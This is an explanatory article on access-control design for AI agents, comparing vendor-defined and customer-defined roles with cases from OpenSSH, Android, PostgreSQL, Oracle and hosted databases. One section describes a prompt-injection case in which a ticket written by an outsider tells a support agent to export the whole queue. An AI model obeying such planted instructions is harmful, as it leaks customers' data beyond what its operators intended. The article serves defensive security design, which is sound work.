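# Permission design for AI agents and their tools: separating vendor-controlled roles from customer-defined roles

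## Roles, their owners and AI agents

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which actions a person or program may perform on which data and services. AI agents are a new kind of user. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It might search a mailbox, open a message and write a file, choosing each call based on the last result. Companies that sell agent platforms ship them with ready-made sets of permissions and usually let customers write their own. The vendor can revise its ready-made sets after customers have started using them, so an agent's permissions may change without the customer changing a setting.

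### Permissions, principals and roles

A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading support tickets. A principal is any identity that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program or an agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the principal "the unit of accountability", because a log of who did what can't distinguish between people, programs or agents that share an identity.

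Few organisations hand out permissions one at a time. They bundle them into roles, and a role has two parts that people tend to run together. The role definition is the list of permissions that the role contains. The role assignment is the act or record that gives the role to a principal, normally within a scope, meaning the set of resources on which the permissions apply. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* has a plain example: an administrator assigns the Contributor role to the marketing group for one group of resources, "pharma-sales". The marketing staff can then create or manage anything in pharma-sales and nothing outside it, unless another assignment lets them. ("Role" in this sense has nothing to do with the system, developer or user label on the messages that a language model receives.)

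*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) centres its formal account on the separation between defining a role and assigning it, with one relation linking permissions to roles and another linking users to roles. It cites a study of 28 organisations by the US standards institute NIST, which found that the members of a role change faster than its permissions. The study also found it desirable to let administrators add and remove members without letting them change what a role permits. The paper starts, however, from the assumption that a single security officer is the only person who can change either relation. That assumption fails on a commercial platform, where the vendor defines the roles and the customer, a separate company, assigns them.

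### What the vendor owns

A vendor role is one whose definition the vendor owns and may change, though the customer decides who gets the role. Products label such roles built-in, predefined, system, reserved or managed. A customer role, usually labelled a custom role, is one whose definition the customer owns.

Vendors also create principals called service identities, which they manage so that their services can act inside a customer's account. One example is the Google-managed identity under which agents can run on Vertex AI. A service identity holds roles and is not itself a role, though the two are easy to confuse because the identity arrives with permissions attached. When a service identity holds a vendor role, the vendor controls both the actor and the list of actions it is permitted to take.

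A generated role is one that the vendor's setup tool creates and the customer then owns, as with the roles that Amazon's agent tooling can create. The vendor cannot revise the role without the customer's knowledge, which protects the customer from unexpected additions. However, if the vendor discovers that its template grants too many permissions, correcting the template helps only customers who run the setup afterwards. Existing customers keep the excess permissions until they edit the role themselves.

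### An agent's permissions at a given moment

Let an agent hold n roles at time t, and let Dᵢ(t) be the set of permissions in the definition of role i at that time. The agent's permissions are the union of those sets:

P(t) = D₁(t) ∪ D₂(t) ∪ … ∪ Dₙ(t)

A cap is a limit set by the customer that a principal's permissions cannot exceed, whatever roles it holds. With a cap C, the agent gets only what lies both in the union and in the cap:

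P(t) = (D₁(t) ∪ D₂(t) ∪ … ∪ Dₙ(t)) ∩ C

The union comes from Sandhu and colleagues. In their model, a user opens a session and activates some of the roles he or she holds, and the union covers only those active roles. The formula above simplifies this by treating every role as active. Microsoft also describes Azure roles as additive, and notes that adding a narrow role to a broad one therefore has no effect. A user who is a Contributor for a whole subscription remains one even on a resource group where she is also assigned the Reader role. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the intersection for permissions boundaries. According to its *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, effective permissions are the intersection of the policies that grant access and the boundary that limits it.

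Suppose a support agent has a vendor role with two permissions, "read tickets" and "update tickets", and a customer role with one, "search knowledge base", for a total of three. The vendor then adds "export tickets" to its role. Without a cap, the agent now has four permissions, and the customer's records contain no event because no assignment or customer role changed. If the customer had set a cap listing the original three, the union of the roles' permissions would still grow to four, but its intersection with the cap would stay at three, and an attempt to export tickets would fail. The cap grants no permissions itself. If the customer also listed "delete tickets" in it, the agent still could not delete a ticket, because neither role includes that permission.

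A customer's cap that allows "every action on tickets" would have let the export through, and so would one that forbids only deletion. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything nobody considered stays out of reach. A cap may also not apply to every grant. In AWS, a policy attached to a resource can give a user in the same account access that the boundary never listed, so customers need to know which grants a product's cap covers.

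Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the rules for changing access mattered at least as much as the access itself. They illustrated this with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, an auditor checks whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara could change the rule that governs the file, then whether O'Hara could change who may change that rule, and so on. When an agent has a vendor-controlled role, these checks extend beyond the customer's organisation to the vendor. An auditor therefore has to establish who defines, assigns and may change the role, and then whether the customer is told of a change and can refuse or limit it.

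### Adopt, copy, extend or cap

A customer can use a vendor role in four ways. It can adopt the role unchanged. It can copy the definition into a customer role and assign the copy instead. It can leave the vendor's definition unchanged and add its own permissions through a second role or, where the product allows it, a role that inherits from the vendor's. It can also cap the role's permissions.

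Customers of Kore.ai, whose Agent Platform is used to build and run agents, can adopt the company's system roles or, in some cases, copy them. These roles apply to the people who build and manage agents, but the same ownership rule matters for agents. According to Kore.ai's *Role Management*, customers cannot modify or delete a system role, but they can duplicate it, which copies its name, type and permission settings into a new custom role that they can edit. Custom roles exist for accounts and tools but not for agentic apps, so a customer that finds the App Developer role too broad (it includes full access to guardrails) can choose a narrower system role but cannot create a custom one.

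Kore.ai states that changes to the duplicate do not affect the original, but it does not say whether changes to the original affect the duplicate. Presumably they do not, since duplication creates a separate role. Google Cloud's *Maintaining custom roles with Deployment Manager* states explicitly that a custom role does not inherit new permissions when a service gains them, so someone must add them by hand. For example, in March 2025 Google Cloud's *IAM permissions change log* recorded a new permission in a predefined role for Apigee, a Google product for managing programming interfaces. A customer's copy of that role would not have received it.

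Customers who copy a role to avoid unwanted additions sometimes forget that they will also miss the vendor's removals. In an older announcement of custom roles, Google Cloud told customers that, unlike with predefined roles, they control if and when permissions are "added or removed". If the vendor finds a dangerous permission in its role and removes it, the correction reaches customers who use that role but not those who copied it.

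Suppose the support agent's vendor adds "export tickets" and some months later removes "update tickets" after finding that it allowed too much. Each row below starts from the vendor's original two permissions. The extending customer adds "search knowledge base", and the capping customer limits the agent to the original two.

| Customer's choice | After the addition | After the later removal |
|---|---|---|
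| Adopt | read, update, export | read, export |
| Copy | read, update | read, update |
| Extend | read, update, export, search | read, export, search |
| Cap | read, update | read |

Only the cap blocks the vendor's addition while still applying its reduction. However, a useful new permission is unavailable until somebody revises the cap, and a removal can break a working agent, just as it can under adoption. A less obvious problem with extending is that if the customer's additional role also includes "update tickets", the union keeps that permission after the vendor withdraws it.

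All of this assumes that the customer finds out when a vendor changes a role. Kore.ai's list of roles has a "Last Updated On" column, which Kore.ai leaves blank for system roles, explaining that they "cannot be modified". Customers cannot modify these roles, but Kore.ai does revise permissions in another of its products. Its *AI For Service Release Notes* (2026) include the splitting of the configuration permissions for two kinds of wallboard, or live display. The notes do not show that any system role on Agent Platform has changed, but if one did, an administrator would not see the date of the change in the blank column.

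### Least privilege, two keys and the confused deputy

Least privilege means that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly by the damage it prevents when something goes wrong, and added that it shortens investigations because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. Vendor roles are hard to reconcile with least privilege because a vendor writes one definition for thousands of customers, and a definition that works for all of them will include some permissions that most of them do not need. Using roles does not guarantee least privilege either. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged that a security officer can configure roles in ways that violate it.

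Saltzer and Schroeder also described "separation of privilege", the principle that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key, because different people or organisations can hold them. They credited the idea to R. Needham and gave the bank safe-deposit box as an example. A customer's cap on a vendor role applies the same principle, since the agent can export tickets only if both the vendor's definition and the customer's cap allow it. The similar term "privilege separation" refers instead to splitting one program so that a small part keeps the powerful permissions and the larger part runs without them.

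A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged caller induces to misuse its authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted a compiler to record usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler let any user name a file to receive debugging output. A user who had no right to write to the billing file supplied its name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. The compiler had authority from both its caller and its own permission, but could not specify which one it was using for a given write.

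Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and authorises access to it. His diagnosis matters more for vendor roles. He argued that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. A vendor that adds a permission to a working agent's role does the same thing to many customers at once.

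### Why agents raise the stakes

In conventional software, a new permission usually goes unused until a programmer writes code that uses it. An AI agent may need no new code, because the model chooses among all the tool calls open to it, and a call that used to fail for lack of permission can succeed once the permission is granted. If each tool performs one narrow operation, an extra permission still goes unused until someone adds a matching tool, but some platforms supply very general tools. According to the documentation for Agent Builder, a product of the search software company Elastic, every agent can call Elastic's APIs with all the privileges of the user or API key it runs under, including privileges unrelated to agents. Some of these operations run without a confirmation prompt.

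Least privilege is also harder to define for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check, and the permissions it needs change with the task. An agent told to comment on one issue in a software tracker needs to reach that issue and write in the comment box. If it is then told to summarise the issue, it no longer needs to write anything. A role that lasts for months has to cover both tasks and many others, so it will be too broad for nearly every one of them.

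That surplus would matter less if agents reliably ignored instructions from strangers. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that they cannot, because language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. He called the models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, he argued, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the harm. In his view, an attacker who steers an agent can do, at worst, whatever they could do with direct access to its tools. The support agent reads tickets written by outsiders, and one of those tickets could contain an instruction to export the whole queue. That instruction fails as long as the agent lacks permission to export. Once the vendor adds the permission, the same instruction could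 succeed, even though nobody has attacked the vendor and the agent's own instructions have not changed.

Shared identities add to the exposure. Elastic lets an agent run under a service account, so its tools can read whatever the account's role allows. If a company routes a department's requests through one such account, a colleague with no right to some records can obtain them by asking the agent, and the data access log will record the account rather than the colleague. Elastic's documentation shows that this arrangement is possible, but not how common it is. Where it exists, adding a permission to the account's role expands what everyone using the account can access.

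## Operating systems: OpenSSH and Android

Server programs had the support agent's problem decades before AI agents existed, because they read input from strangers while holding privileges that the strangers lack. One example is sshd, the server program in OpenSSH, a free implementation of the SSH protocol for logging in to remote computers. Anyone who can reach the machine can send data to sshd before proving who they are, but sshd needs the privileges of root, the Unix superuser, to check passwords and open terminals. In early versions, a single process did all of this for each connection, so a bug in the packet-handling code could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

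### OpenSSH's monitor and child

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described how they split that process in two. A small parent process, the monitor, keeps root's privileges and starts a child process without them to handle the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused user identity and can see only an empty directory, where it cannot create files. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request, carries it out and returns the result.

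The monitor accepts only the requests in a fixed table, and only at the right stage of the login:

| Stage | Requests the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| Start of connection | Parameters for the key exchange; a signature proving the server's identity |
| After the key exchange | Whether a given user name may log in |
| After the user name check | Whether a password or public key is valid |
| After login | Parameters and a signature for new keys; opening or closing a terminal |

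Some of these requests work only once per connection. If the child sends a request that the table does not allow at that stage, the monitor shuts down.

The child's requests to the monitor are narrow. When the child needs a signature made with the server's private key, it sends the monitor a hash and gets the signature back. It never receives the key, so an attacker who takes over the child cannot steal it. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens it and passes the child a reference to that one open file, which is close to Hardy's idea of a capability.

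The hardest step comes after login, when the child must take on the authenticated user's identity. An unprivileged Unix process cannot change its identity, so the child passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new process, which switches to the user's identity, then unpacks and loads the state. Because the monitor does not unpack the state itself, corrupted data from the old child does not harm it.

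An attacker who controls the child can send any request that the table currently allows, but cannot add to the table, because it is in the monitor's memory and Unix stops one process from altering another's memory. Like the child, a language model reads hostile input, so the list of permitted tool calls has to sit outside the model, where the agent's own tools cannot change it. A support agent that could edit its own role would not meet this requirement, even if its list of permissions were short.

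### How much the split protects

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code (68%) that ran without privilege and 8,391 (32%) that ran with it, including third-party libraries. Of OpenSSH's own code, 75% ran without privilege. They estimated that if programming errors are spread evenly, about two thirds of new ones would no longer let an attacker gain privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it may be too low, because the code that parses network data is the easiest for a stranger to reach and most of it moved to the unprivileged side.

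Better evidence comes from five actual flaws, each of which could have given an attacker root. Three required no login: an integer overflow in a packet-processing function, a bug in the zlib compression library, and an error in challenge-response authentication. With the split, an attacker who exploited any of these would control only the unprivileged child. The other two, in the code for channels and for passing Kerberos tickets, required a valid account, and with the split, exploiting them would give the user no additional privileges. The zlib bug is the strongest evidence because an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found a bug in a separate library.

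The designers did this analysis themselves, on flaws they selected. But some of the flaws were unknown when they built the split, so the design was not simply fitted to past failures. They changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000, and the average login took less than a hundredth of a second longer.

The split does not protect against mistakes in the privileged part. In 2024 the security firm Qualys found one, a timing flaw that let an attacker without an account run code as root. The split did not contain the flaw because it "affects sshd's privileged code, which is not sandboxed" (Openwall, 2024). OpenSSH had been safe from this flaw since version 4.4, but version 8.5 accidentally removed the line that guarded against it. Although an attacker could not use the table to widen the child's powers, the owner of the privileged part had weakened that part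 in an ordinary update, which administrators installed to keep their servers up to date.

### Separate programs

In the original design, the monitor and its child are separate processes running the same program. The monitor creates the child by copying itself, so both start with the same code in memory. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (May 2024) announced that OpenSSH would be split into several programs, with the eventual aim of putting all the privileged code in a different program from the unprivileged code. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, Miller (July 2024) set out the remaining steps, after which the processes would inherit no memory from each other and share very little code.

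The OpenSSH release notes (2026) describe how later versions extended this separation. Version 9.8, in July 2024, separated the program that listens for connections from the one that handles each session. It also removed support for running without privilege separation, which administrators could already do only by changing the code. Version 10.0, in 2025, moved user authentication into a separate program, so the code that anyone can reach before logging in no longer shares memory with the rest. Version 10.4, in July 2026, tightened the checks on the state that these programs pass to each other. Provos and colleagues had warned in 2003 that an attacker in control of the child process would attack this interface next.

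OpenSSH's developers define the table of requests and can change it in any release, and the monitor applies it. Administrators can learn of changes to the split from the release notes. They can refuse a change by staying on an old version, but they then miss security fixes, much like a customer who copies a vendor role. OpenSSH is a simple case in that a single project writes both the trusted and the untrusted code and no outsider adds entries to the table, whereas Android lets outsiders add their own definitions.

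### System and custom permissions on Android

Android runs each app as a separate user in its own sandbox. To use anything outside its sandbox, an app must request a permission in its manifest, a file that ships with the app. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Android's permission check as an example of a well-placed boundary because it sits between apps and protected services, where a request has a clear meaning, such as "use the camera". Many agents have no such boundary. If an agent works through clicks and keystrokes, a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish reading a page from submitting a form.

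Android defines the permissions that protect the camera, text messages and other parts of the phone. Apps can also define their own, known as custom permissions, to control how other apps use their data and functions. One e-book app, for example, defines a permission for reading its database of books. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Android Custom Permissions Demystified*, examined 208,987 apps and found that about a quarter defined at least one custom permission.

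On Android, whoever defines a permission also chooses its protection level. The system grants a "normal" permission automatically at installation. It grants a "signature" permission only if the requesting app is signed with the same developer certificate as the app that defined the permission. For a "dangerous" permission it asks the user, who can later revoke this kind of grant but not the other two.

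Dangerous permissions also belong to groups, which are the closest thing Android has to roles. Once a user grants an app one permission in a group, Android grants any others the app requests from that group without asking again. Developers may put their custom permissions in the system's groups, and Google recommends this because it simplifies what the user sees.

The first app to define a permission name owns it. System apps are installed first on every phone, so they own the names of all the system permissions in that version of Android. The rule is riskier between ordinary apps, because an app can claim a name before the app that relies on it is installed. CommonsWare warned developers about this "first one in wins" strategy in *Vulnerabilities with Custom Permissions* (2014). According to Li and colleagues, Google did not accept it as a flaw.

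In *Resolving the Predicament of Android Custom Permissions*, Tuncay, Demetriou and colleagues (2018) claimed the name of a permission that protected another app. This let them read medical records stored in CareZone, a health app, and start calls through Skype. They also reached the system's own permissions. An app could define a normal permission, receive it automatically, and then redefine it as dangerous in an update. The app kept the grant, so it held a dangerous permission that the user had never approved, and Android's rule for permission groups could extend this to the camera or microphone.

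### How an old grant became a new one

In Android 10, Google blocked updates that changed a permission from normal or signature to dangerous. Li and colleagues soon got around the block by deleting the permission's definition in one update and restoring it as dangerous in a later one. They suspected that more such sequences existed and built a tool, CuPerFuzzer, to look for them.

The tool treats Android as a black box. It installs a test app that defines a custom permission and requests it along with system permissions. It then runs up to five further operations in random order, each of which installs an altered version of the app, uninstalls the app, or upgrades the phone from Android 9 to Android 10. The tool never approves a permission on the user's behalf, so any dangerous permission the app holds at the end is a failure of the system.

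In about 13 days on four phones, the tool ran 40,195 tests, of which 2,384 ended in such a failure. The team reduced the failing runs to 30 minimal sequences, one of which (install an app, then upgrade the phone) accounted for 1,904 of the failures. The 30 sequences resulted from four design flaws, all of which Google confirmed and rated as high severity. No test obtained a signature permission, because Android checks the certificate before granting one.

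Two of the flaws involve changing a permission's definition. In the first, when an app removed a normal or signature permission that it had defined, Android deleted the definition but left other apps' grants in place. If the permission was later redefined under the same name as a dangerous permission in the system's phone group, Android applied the old grants to the new definition. An app with such a grant could then also get the system permission to make calls. The second flaw came from Google's fix for the 2018 attack. After a blocked update, Android's records kept the old protection level while the app's manifest contained the new one. At the next restart, Android reread the manifest and updated its records and the grants to match.

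A system upgrade could have the same effect. Android stopped apps from defining a permission with the name of an existing system permission, but not with a name that a later version would use. Android 10 introduced a dangerous permission called android.permission.ACTIVITY_RECOGNITION. On Android 9, an app could define a normal permission with that name and receive it automatically. During the upgrade, Android took ownership of the name but kept the grant, so the app now had the real system permission. This flaw, too, came from a fix. In an older attack, the app still owned the name after the upgrade, and Google's fix transferred ownership to the system but did not revoke the app's grant.

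The remaining flaw was in the permission groups. Android looked up the groups of system permissions in one source and those of custom permissions in another, and the two disagreed. The source for custom permissions placed every dangerous system permission in a single dummy group, which Google had added to stop apps from querying the real grouping. If an app put its own permission in the dummy group, Android began to treat all the dangerous permissions as one group. A user who had only let the app save files had then, in effect, also given it access to the camera and text messages. Android's developers commented that the grouping "was never meant to be authoritative".

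Not all of these would make practical attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledged that one requires the user to reinstall an app after removing it, which many people would not do. They did not test this with real users. The upgrade flaw needed only an installed app and a routine upgrade.

### Separating the two kinds, or revoking the grant

Tuncay and colleagues traced the problem to Android's failure to separate system permissions, which a trusted party defines, from custom permissions, which anyone can define. (A later flaw in Microsoft Entra also arose from shared object types.) Their proposed design, Cusper, handles system and custom permissions separately and has the operating system tie each custom permission's name to the signature of the developer who defined it. They built it into Android with negligible overhead. They also modelled both designs formally and found that the existing one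 violated two basic security properties that Cusper satisfied. The modelling tool checks only cases up to a chosen size, so this is strong evidence but not a general proof.

Li and colleagues rejected full separation. They agreed that it would prevent many risks, but argued that it would go against Android's policy of managing all permissions alike, require extensive code changes, and leave the underlying inconsistencies unfixed. They proposed two rules for all permissions. First, the system should revoke existing grants if a permission's owner, group or protection level changes, because the user approved only the original. Second, the system's definition of a permission should always match its owner's declaration. They also suggested small repairs for the immediate flaws, of the kind Google preferred: revoking grants when a definition disappears, changes or passes to the system, and deleting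 the dummy group.

Their own results suggest that each side is partly right. In 101 of the 2,384 failures, the app gained only a custom permission at a higher level, which separation alone would not have prevented. Separate names and groups would probably have stopped the escalation in the other 2,283, which involved system permissions. These proportions depend on how the tool chose its tests, so they do not show how common each problem is on real phones. Separate groups would also have required few changes from developers, since only about 6% of the custom permissions in the 2021 sample used a system group.

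The case for separation looks stronger because two of the four flaws came from fixes that blocked one attack but left another path open. In 2022, an extended study by Li and colleagues added restarts to the operations under test and found two more design flaws, though Google rated these only moderate and low. Removed definitions had caused problems before. Google's guidance on Android Developers warns that before Android 10, malicious apps might still use a signature permission after its definition was gone. Neither approach can protect apps from developers who use the mechanism carelessly. *Understanding the bad development practices of Android custom permissions in the wild* (2025) identifies nine common patterns of such misuse.

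Android's history supports two requirements for any platform where a vendor and its customers both write definitions. The first is that only the vendor can claim names reserved for the system. The upgrade flaw showed that checking new names against the current list of system names is not enough, because the list grows. Li and colleagues counted 88 system permissions in Android 10 that Android 9 lacked. The vendor has to reserve a range of names in advance, or identify each definition by its owner as well as its name.

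The second requirement is that an update must not extend an old grant to new permissions. On Android, the risk came from app developers, but with a vendor role, the vendor itself can change what an existing assignment allows. Revoking every grant after a change, as Li and colleagues proposed, would be too disruptive here because an agent would stop working each time the vendor revised its role. A platform could instead keep the permissions the customer has already accepted and hold back only the additions. For the support agent, "export tickets" would wait for an administrator's approval, while the removal of "update tickets" would take effect at once.

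## Databases: PostgreSQL, Oracle and Supabase

PostgreSQL, a free database server, has the reserved range of names that Android lacked. Its developers supply ready-made roles whose names all start with "pg_", and the server doesn't let customers create roles with that prefix. A new version can therefore add a role without taking a name that a customer already uses.

PostgreSQL uses the word "role" more broadly than most products. A role can be an account that can log in or a bundle of permissions that several accounts share. An administrator assigns the bundle by making an account a member of it. Roles can also have attributes, which are powers over the database as a whole. The superuser attribute lets a role skip every permission check except the right to log in. CREATEROLE lets a role create and manage other roles. BYPASSRLS exempts a role from row-level security, which is rules on a table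 that determine which rows each role can see.

### PostgreSQL's predefined roles

PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* lists 14 ready-made roles for version 16, which range widely in power. Members of pg_signal_backend can cancel another session's query or end that session, unless it belongs to a superuser. Members of pg_read_all_data can read every table, view and sequence, though row-level security still applies to them. Members of pg_execute_server_program can run programs on the database server as the operating-system user that runs the database. The manual advises granting this role with great care, because a member could use it to become a superuser.

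Administrators can grant these roles but cannot edit them. Supabase (2021), a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, explained that trying to drop or alter one produces an error stating that the role is reserved. The manual called them "default roles" up to version 13, although a "default" usually means a starting value that the user can replace. According to Crunchy Data's *Default Roles Renamed to Predefined Roles*, the developers changed the term in version 14 because the system installs these roles when it creates the database and nobody can change them.

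Customers can't change the predefined roles, but PostgreSQL's developers can. They state in the manual that each role's permissions may change as they add capabilities, and they tell administrators to monitor the release notes. For example, in version 16 pg_read_all_data covers tables, views and sequences. In the July 2026 edition of PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, written for a version still in development, it also covers large objects, which are files that PostgreSQL stores outside ordinary tables. If a company keeps scanned contracts as large objects and has given a reporting agent pg_read_all_data, the agent will be able to read the contracts after the upgrade, even though no administrator granted it any new permissions.

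A company that runs its own server chooses when to upgrade, so it can read the release notes first and delay the change. The notes are the same for every customer, so the company has to work out for itself which of its accounts hold the affected role. It can avoid the issue by writing a customer role that covers only the tables the agent needs. This would be better for the support agent anyway, since pg_read_all_data covers the whole database and the agent needs only the tickets.

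### Who can assign a predefined role

Protecting the definitions was of limited use while so many users could assign the roles. Before version 16, a user with CREATEROLE could add any account to any role that was not a superuser. Even without the right to run programs on the server, such a user could create a second account and add it to pg_execute_server_program. The second account could then take over the server's operating-system account, and through it the whole database. A post on Hacklines, written before version 16, called CREATEROLE "basically useless" wherever security mattered. The manual told administrators to regard roles with CREATEROLE as almost superusers.

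An auditor who checked only the user's current permissions would have found nothing alarming. To find the danger, the auditor would also have had to ask the second of Saltzer and Schroeder's questions, whether the user could change those permissions.

Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL developer, closed the gap in January 2023. A user with CREATEROLE now needs the ADMIN OPTION on a role to add members to it (Momjian, 2023, *PG 16 draft release notes ready*). The ADMIN OPTION is set on a membership and lets the member grant the role to others. Similarly, a user can give another account an attribute such as BYPASSRLS only if the user has it too. The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row* describes CREATEROLE after the change as permission to manage your own roles rather than everyone's.

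Version 16 also lets administrators grant a role membership that has no effect until the member switches to that role. This protects people from using a powerful role by accident. It would do little to restrain an agent that writes its own SQL, because the agent could include the command to switch.

The manual seems to contradict the new rule. Both the version 16 edition and the one from July 2026 state that administrators, "including roles that have the CREATEROLE privilege", can grant the predefined roles. A reader reported this error in May 2024, in the thread *roles that have the CREATEROLE privilege can no longer GRANT predefined roles* (2024). One reply proposed adding the missing condition that the user must also hold the predefined role with the ADMIN OPTION, which would make the sentence correct. For example, a user with CREATEROLE can grant pg_monitor if a superuser has first granted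 it to them with the ADMIN OPTION. The developers tightened the rule but did not update this sentence, so an administrator who relies on it will think users with CREATEROLE have more power than they do.

Under the new rule, if somebody deletes the account that created a user, there may be no ordinary administrator who still has the ADMIN OPTION on that user, and only a superuser can then manage that user. Tomas Vondra asked in *Orphaned users in PG16 and above can only be managed by Superusers* (2025) whether the developers had intended the change that causes this, and another participant confirmed that they had. A company with its own server can log in as the superuser and fix the problem, but a customer of a hosted database would need the provider's help.

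### Oracle narrows a role

Oracle once removed most of the permissions from CONNECT, one of the most widely used roles in its database. The role dates from version 7 and had eight permissions, although its name suggests that it only lets a user log in. Members could open a session, alter it, and create tables, views, sequences, synonyms, clusters and links to other databases. Oracle acknowledges that the role appeared in its sample code, documentation and technical papers, and that administrators frequently used it to set up new accounts.

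In Database 10g Release 2, in 2005, Oracle reduced the CONNECT role to a single permission, which lets a user open a session. It cited least privilege, since logging in does not require the other seven permissions the role used to grant. The change applied to existing databases as soon as the customer upgraded them, whereas Kubernetes narrowed one of its default roles only in newly created clusters.

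Oracle said most applications kept working because their tables and views already existed. The cut affected applications that create tables or other objects while they run, and developers whose accounts had no other role. It could also stop a customer from installing an application in a new database if the application's account relied on CONNECT alone. Oracle described these problems but did not report how many customers had them.

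In the manual for the previous release, Oracle had warned administrators against granting CONNECT to users who only needed to log in. It advised them to create their own roles, partly in case Oracle changed its own. Oracle repeated this advice after the cut and said it would deprecate CONNECT and another role, RESOURCE, in future versions. The advice was sound, but many customers had presumably followed the sample code instead.

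Oracle offered customers three ways to restore the access their users needed. A customer could create a role with the seven lost permissions and grant it to everyone who held CONNECT. Alternatively, the customer could record which permissions each account used and write narrower roles to match. In Oracle's sample audit, one account had used only one of the seven, the permission to create tables. The customer could also run a script, supplied with the database, that put all seven permissions back into CONNECT.

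With the script, a customer could refuse the vendor's change entirely, which PostgreSQL does not allow for its predefined roles. But the role's definition then no longer has a single owner. An auditor who finds that an account holds CONNECT must look inside the role in that database to tell whether the account has one permission or eight.

Litchfield (2005), a database administrator, welcomed the cut within weeks in *Connected Thinking*. He called it right but also brave, because it would break applications whose owners had never thought about the permissions they needed. He was less happy with another change in the same release. Oracle had introduced a separate permission for scheduling operating-system scripts and commands, and on upgrade gave it to every user who could already schedule jobs. He would have preferred Oracle to withhold the permission, list the affected users in a report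 and let the administrator grant it where needed.

His proposal resembles the rule suggested by Android's history, that additions should wait for approval, but it goes further by removing something users could already do. An agent that ran a script every night would have stopped until somebody read the report. This is more tolerable than the cut to CONNECT because the report would list the affected accounts before anything failed.

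### Hosted PostgreSQL and the lesser administrator

A company that runs PostgreSQL on its own machine normally holds the superuser account. A cloud provider that hosts the database must keep that account, because a superuser can read files and run programs on the provider's machine. Customers still expect to administer their databases, so the provider gives them an administrator account with fewer privileges. On Cloud SQL, Google keeps the superuser account, cloudsqladmin. The customer's account belongs to a role called cloudsqlsuperuser, which is not a superuser despite its name.

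PostgreSQL offers little between an ordinary user and a superuser, so cloud providers have to build an intermediate level themselves. Some use extensions or special configuration, and others modify the source code. Wiz's *The cloud has an isolation problem* (2022) showed that on several services these changes let customers gain privileges reserved for the provider. The flaws were in the providers' changes, not in PostgreSQL's own code. Wiz, a security company, contacted more than a dozen providers and described two cases in detail.

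PostgreSQL normally lets only a superuser give a table to an arbitrary new owner, but Google also let cloudsqlsuperuser do this. Google added a check on the table's existing owner, but a customer could still make cloudsqladmin the new owner. During routine maintenance, PostgreSQL runs some of the functions attached to a table with the permissions of the table's owner. Like Hardy's compiler, this maintenance code was safe until someone relaxed a rule elsewhere. After Google's change, a function written by the customer could run with Google's authority, which made the database a confused deputy.

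On Azure, Microsoft gave customers PostgreSQL's CREATEROLE privilege, which at the time let them create an account with pg_execute_server_program and use it to run programs on Microsoft's machine. Almost all the other providers that Wiz assessed had blocked this.

What an intruder could do next depended on how well the provider separated its customers' machines. Wiz judged the impact on Cloud SQL relatively small because Google enforced that separation strictly. Google's security team also noticed the researchers at work. On Azure, the researchers combined the flaw with others into a chain they named ExtraReplica, which gave them read access to other customers' databases. According to Wiz, the chain did not affect servers that customers had placed in their own virtual network, and Microsoft knew of no attempt to exploit it.

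Microsoft's *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022) reports that by 13 January 2022 Microsoft had isolated customers' virtual machines from one another and blocked both the extra privileges and the running of programs on new servers. It had also corrected a rule that allowed replication, the copying of a whole database, to anyone whose certificate name merely began with the right text. On 25 February it finished blocking the PostgreSQL feature that runs outside programs on existing servers. Customers did not have to do anything, which is the main advantage of letting the vendor control this level.

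Google offered to contribute its protections to the PostgreSQL project so that every provider could use the same code, but Wiz reported that the project's community was not enthusiastic. Aiven, another hosting company, released its own protections as open source. Each provider had modified PostgreSQL differently, so Wiz could not obtain a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Customers who track vulnerabilities by CVE number would have missed these flaws unless their provider announced them.

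Hosted roles can also depend on two vendors. Databricks, which sells a data platform with hosted PostgreSQL, has an administrative role called databricks_superuser that inherits from pg_read_all_data, pg_write_all_data and pg_monitor. If the PostgreSQL developers add permissions to any of these, databricks_superuser gains them too when Databricks adopts the new version. Customers therefore have to follow the release notes for both PostgreSQL and Databricks. Databricks advises against using this role in automated applications, which would include agents.

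### Supabase's reserved roles

Supabase faced the same problem and described its solution in a 2021 post. Each of its services has its own role in every customer's database. The file storage service, for example, connects as supabase_storage_admin. Customers must not be able to alter these service identities, but Supabase explained that a customer with CREATEROLE could drop the storage role and take their own storage service offline. Without CREATEROLE, however, customers could not manage their own roles in the usual way.

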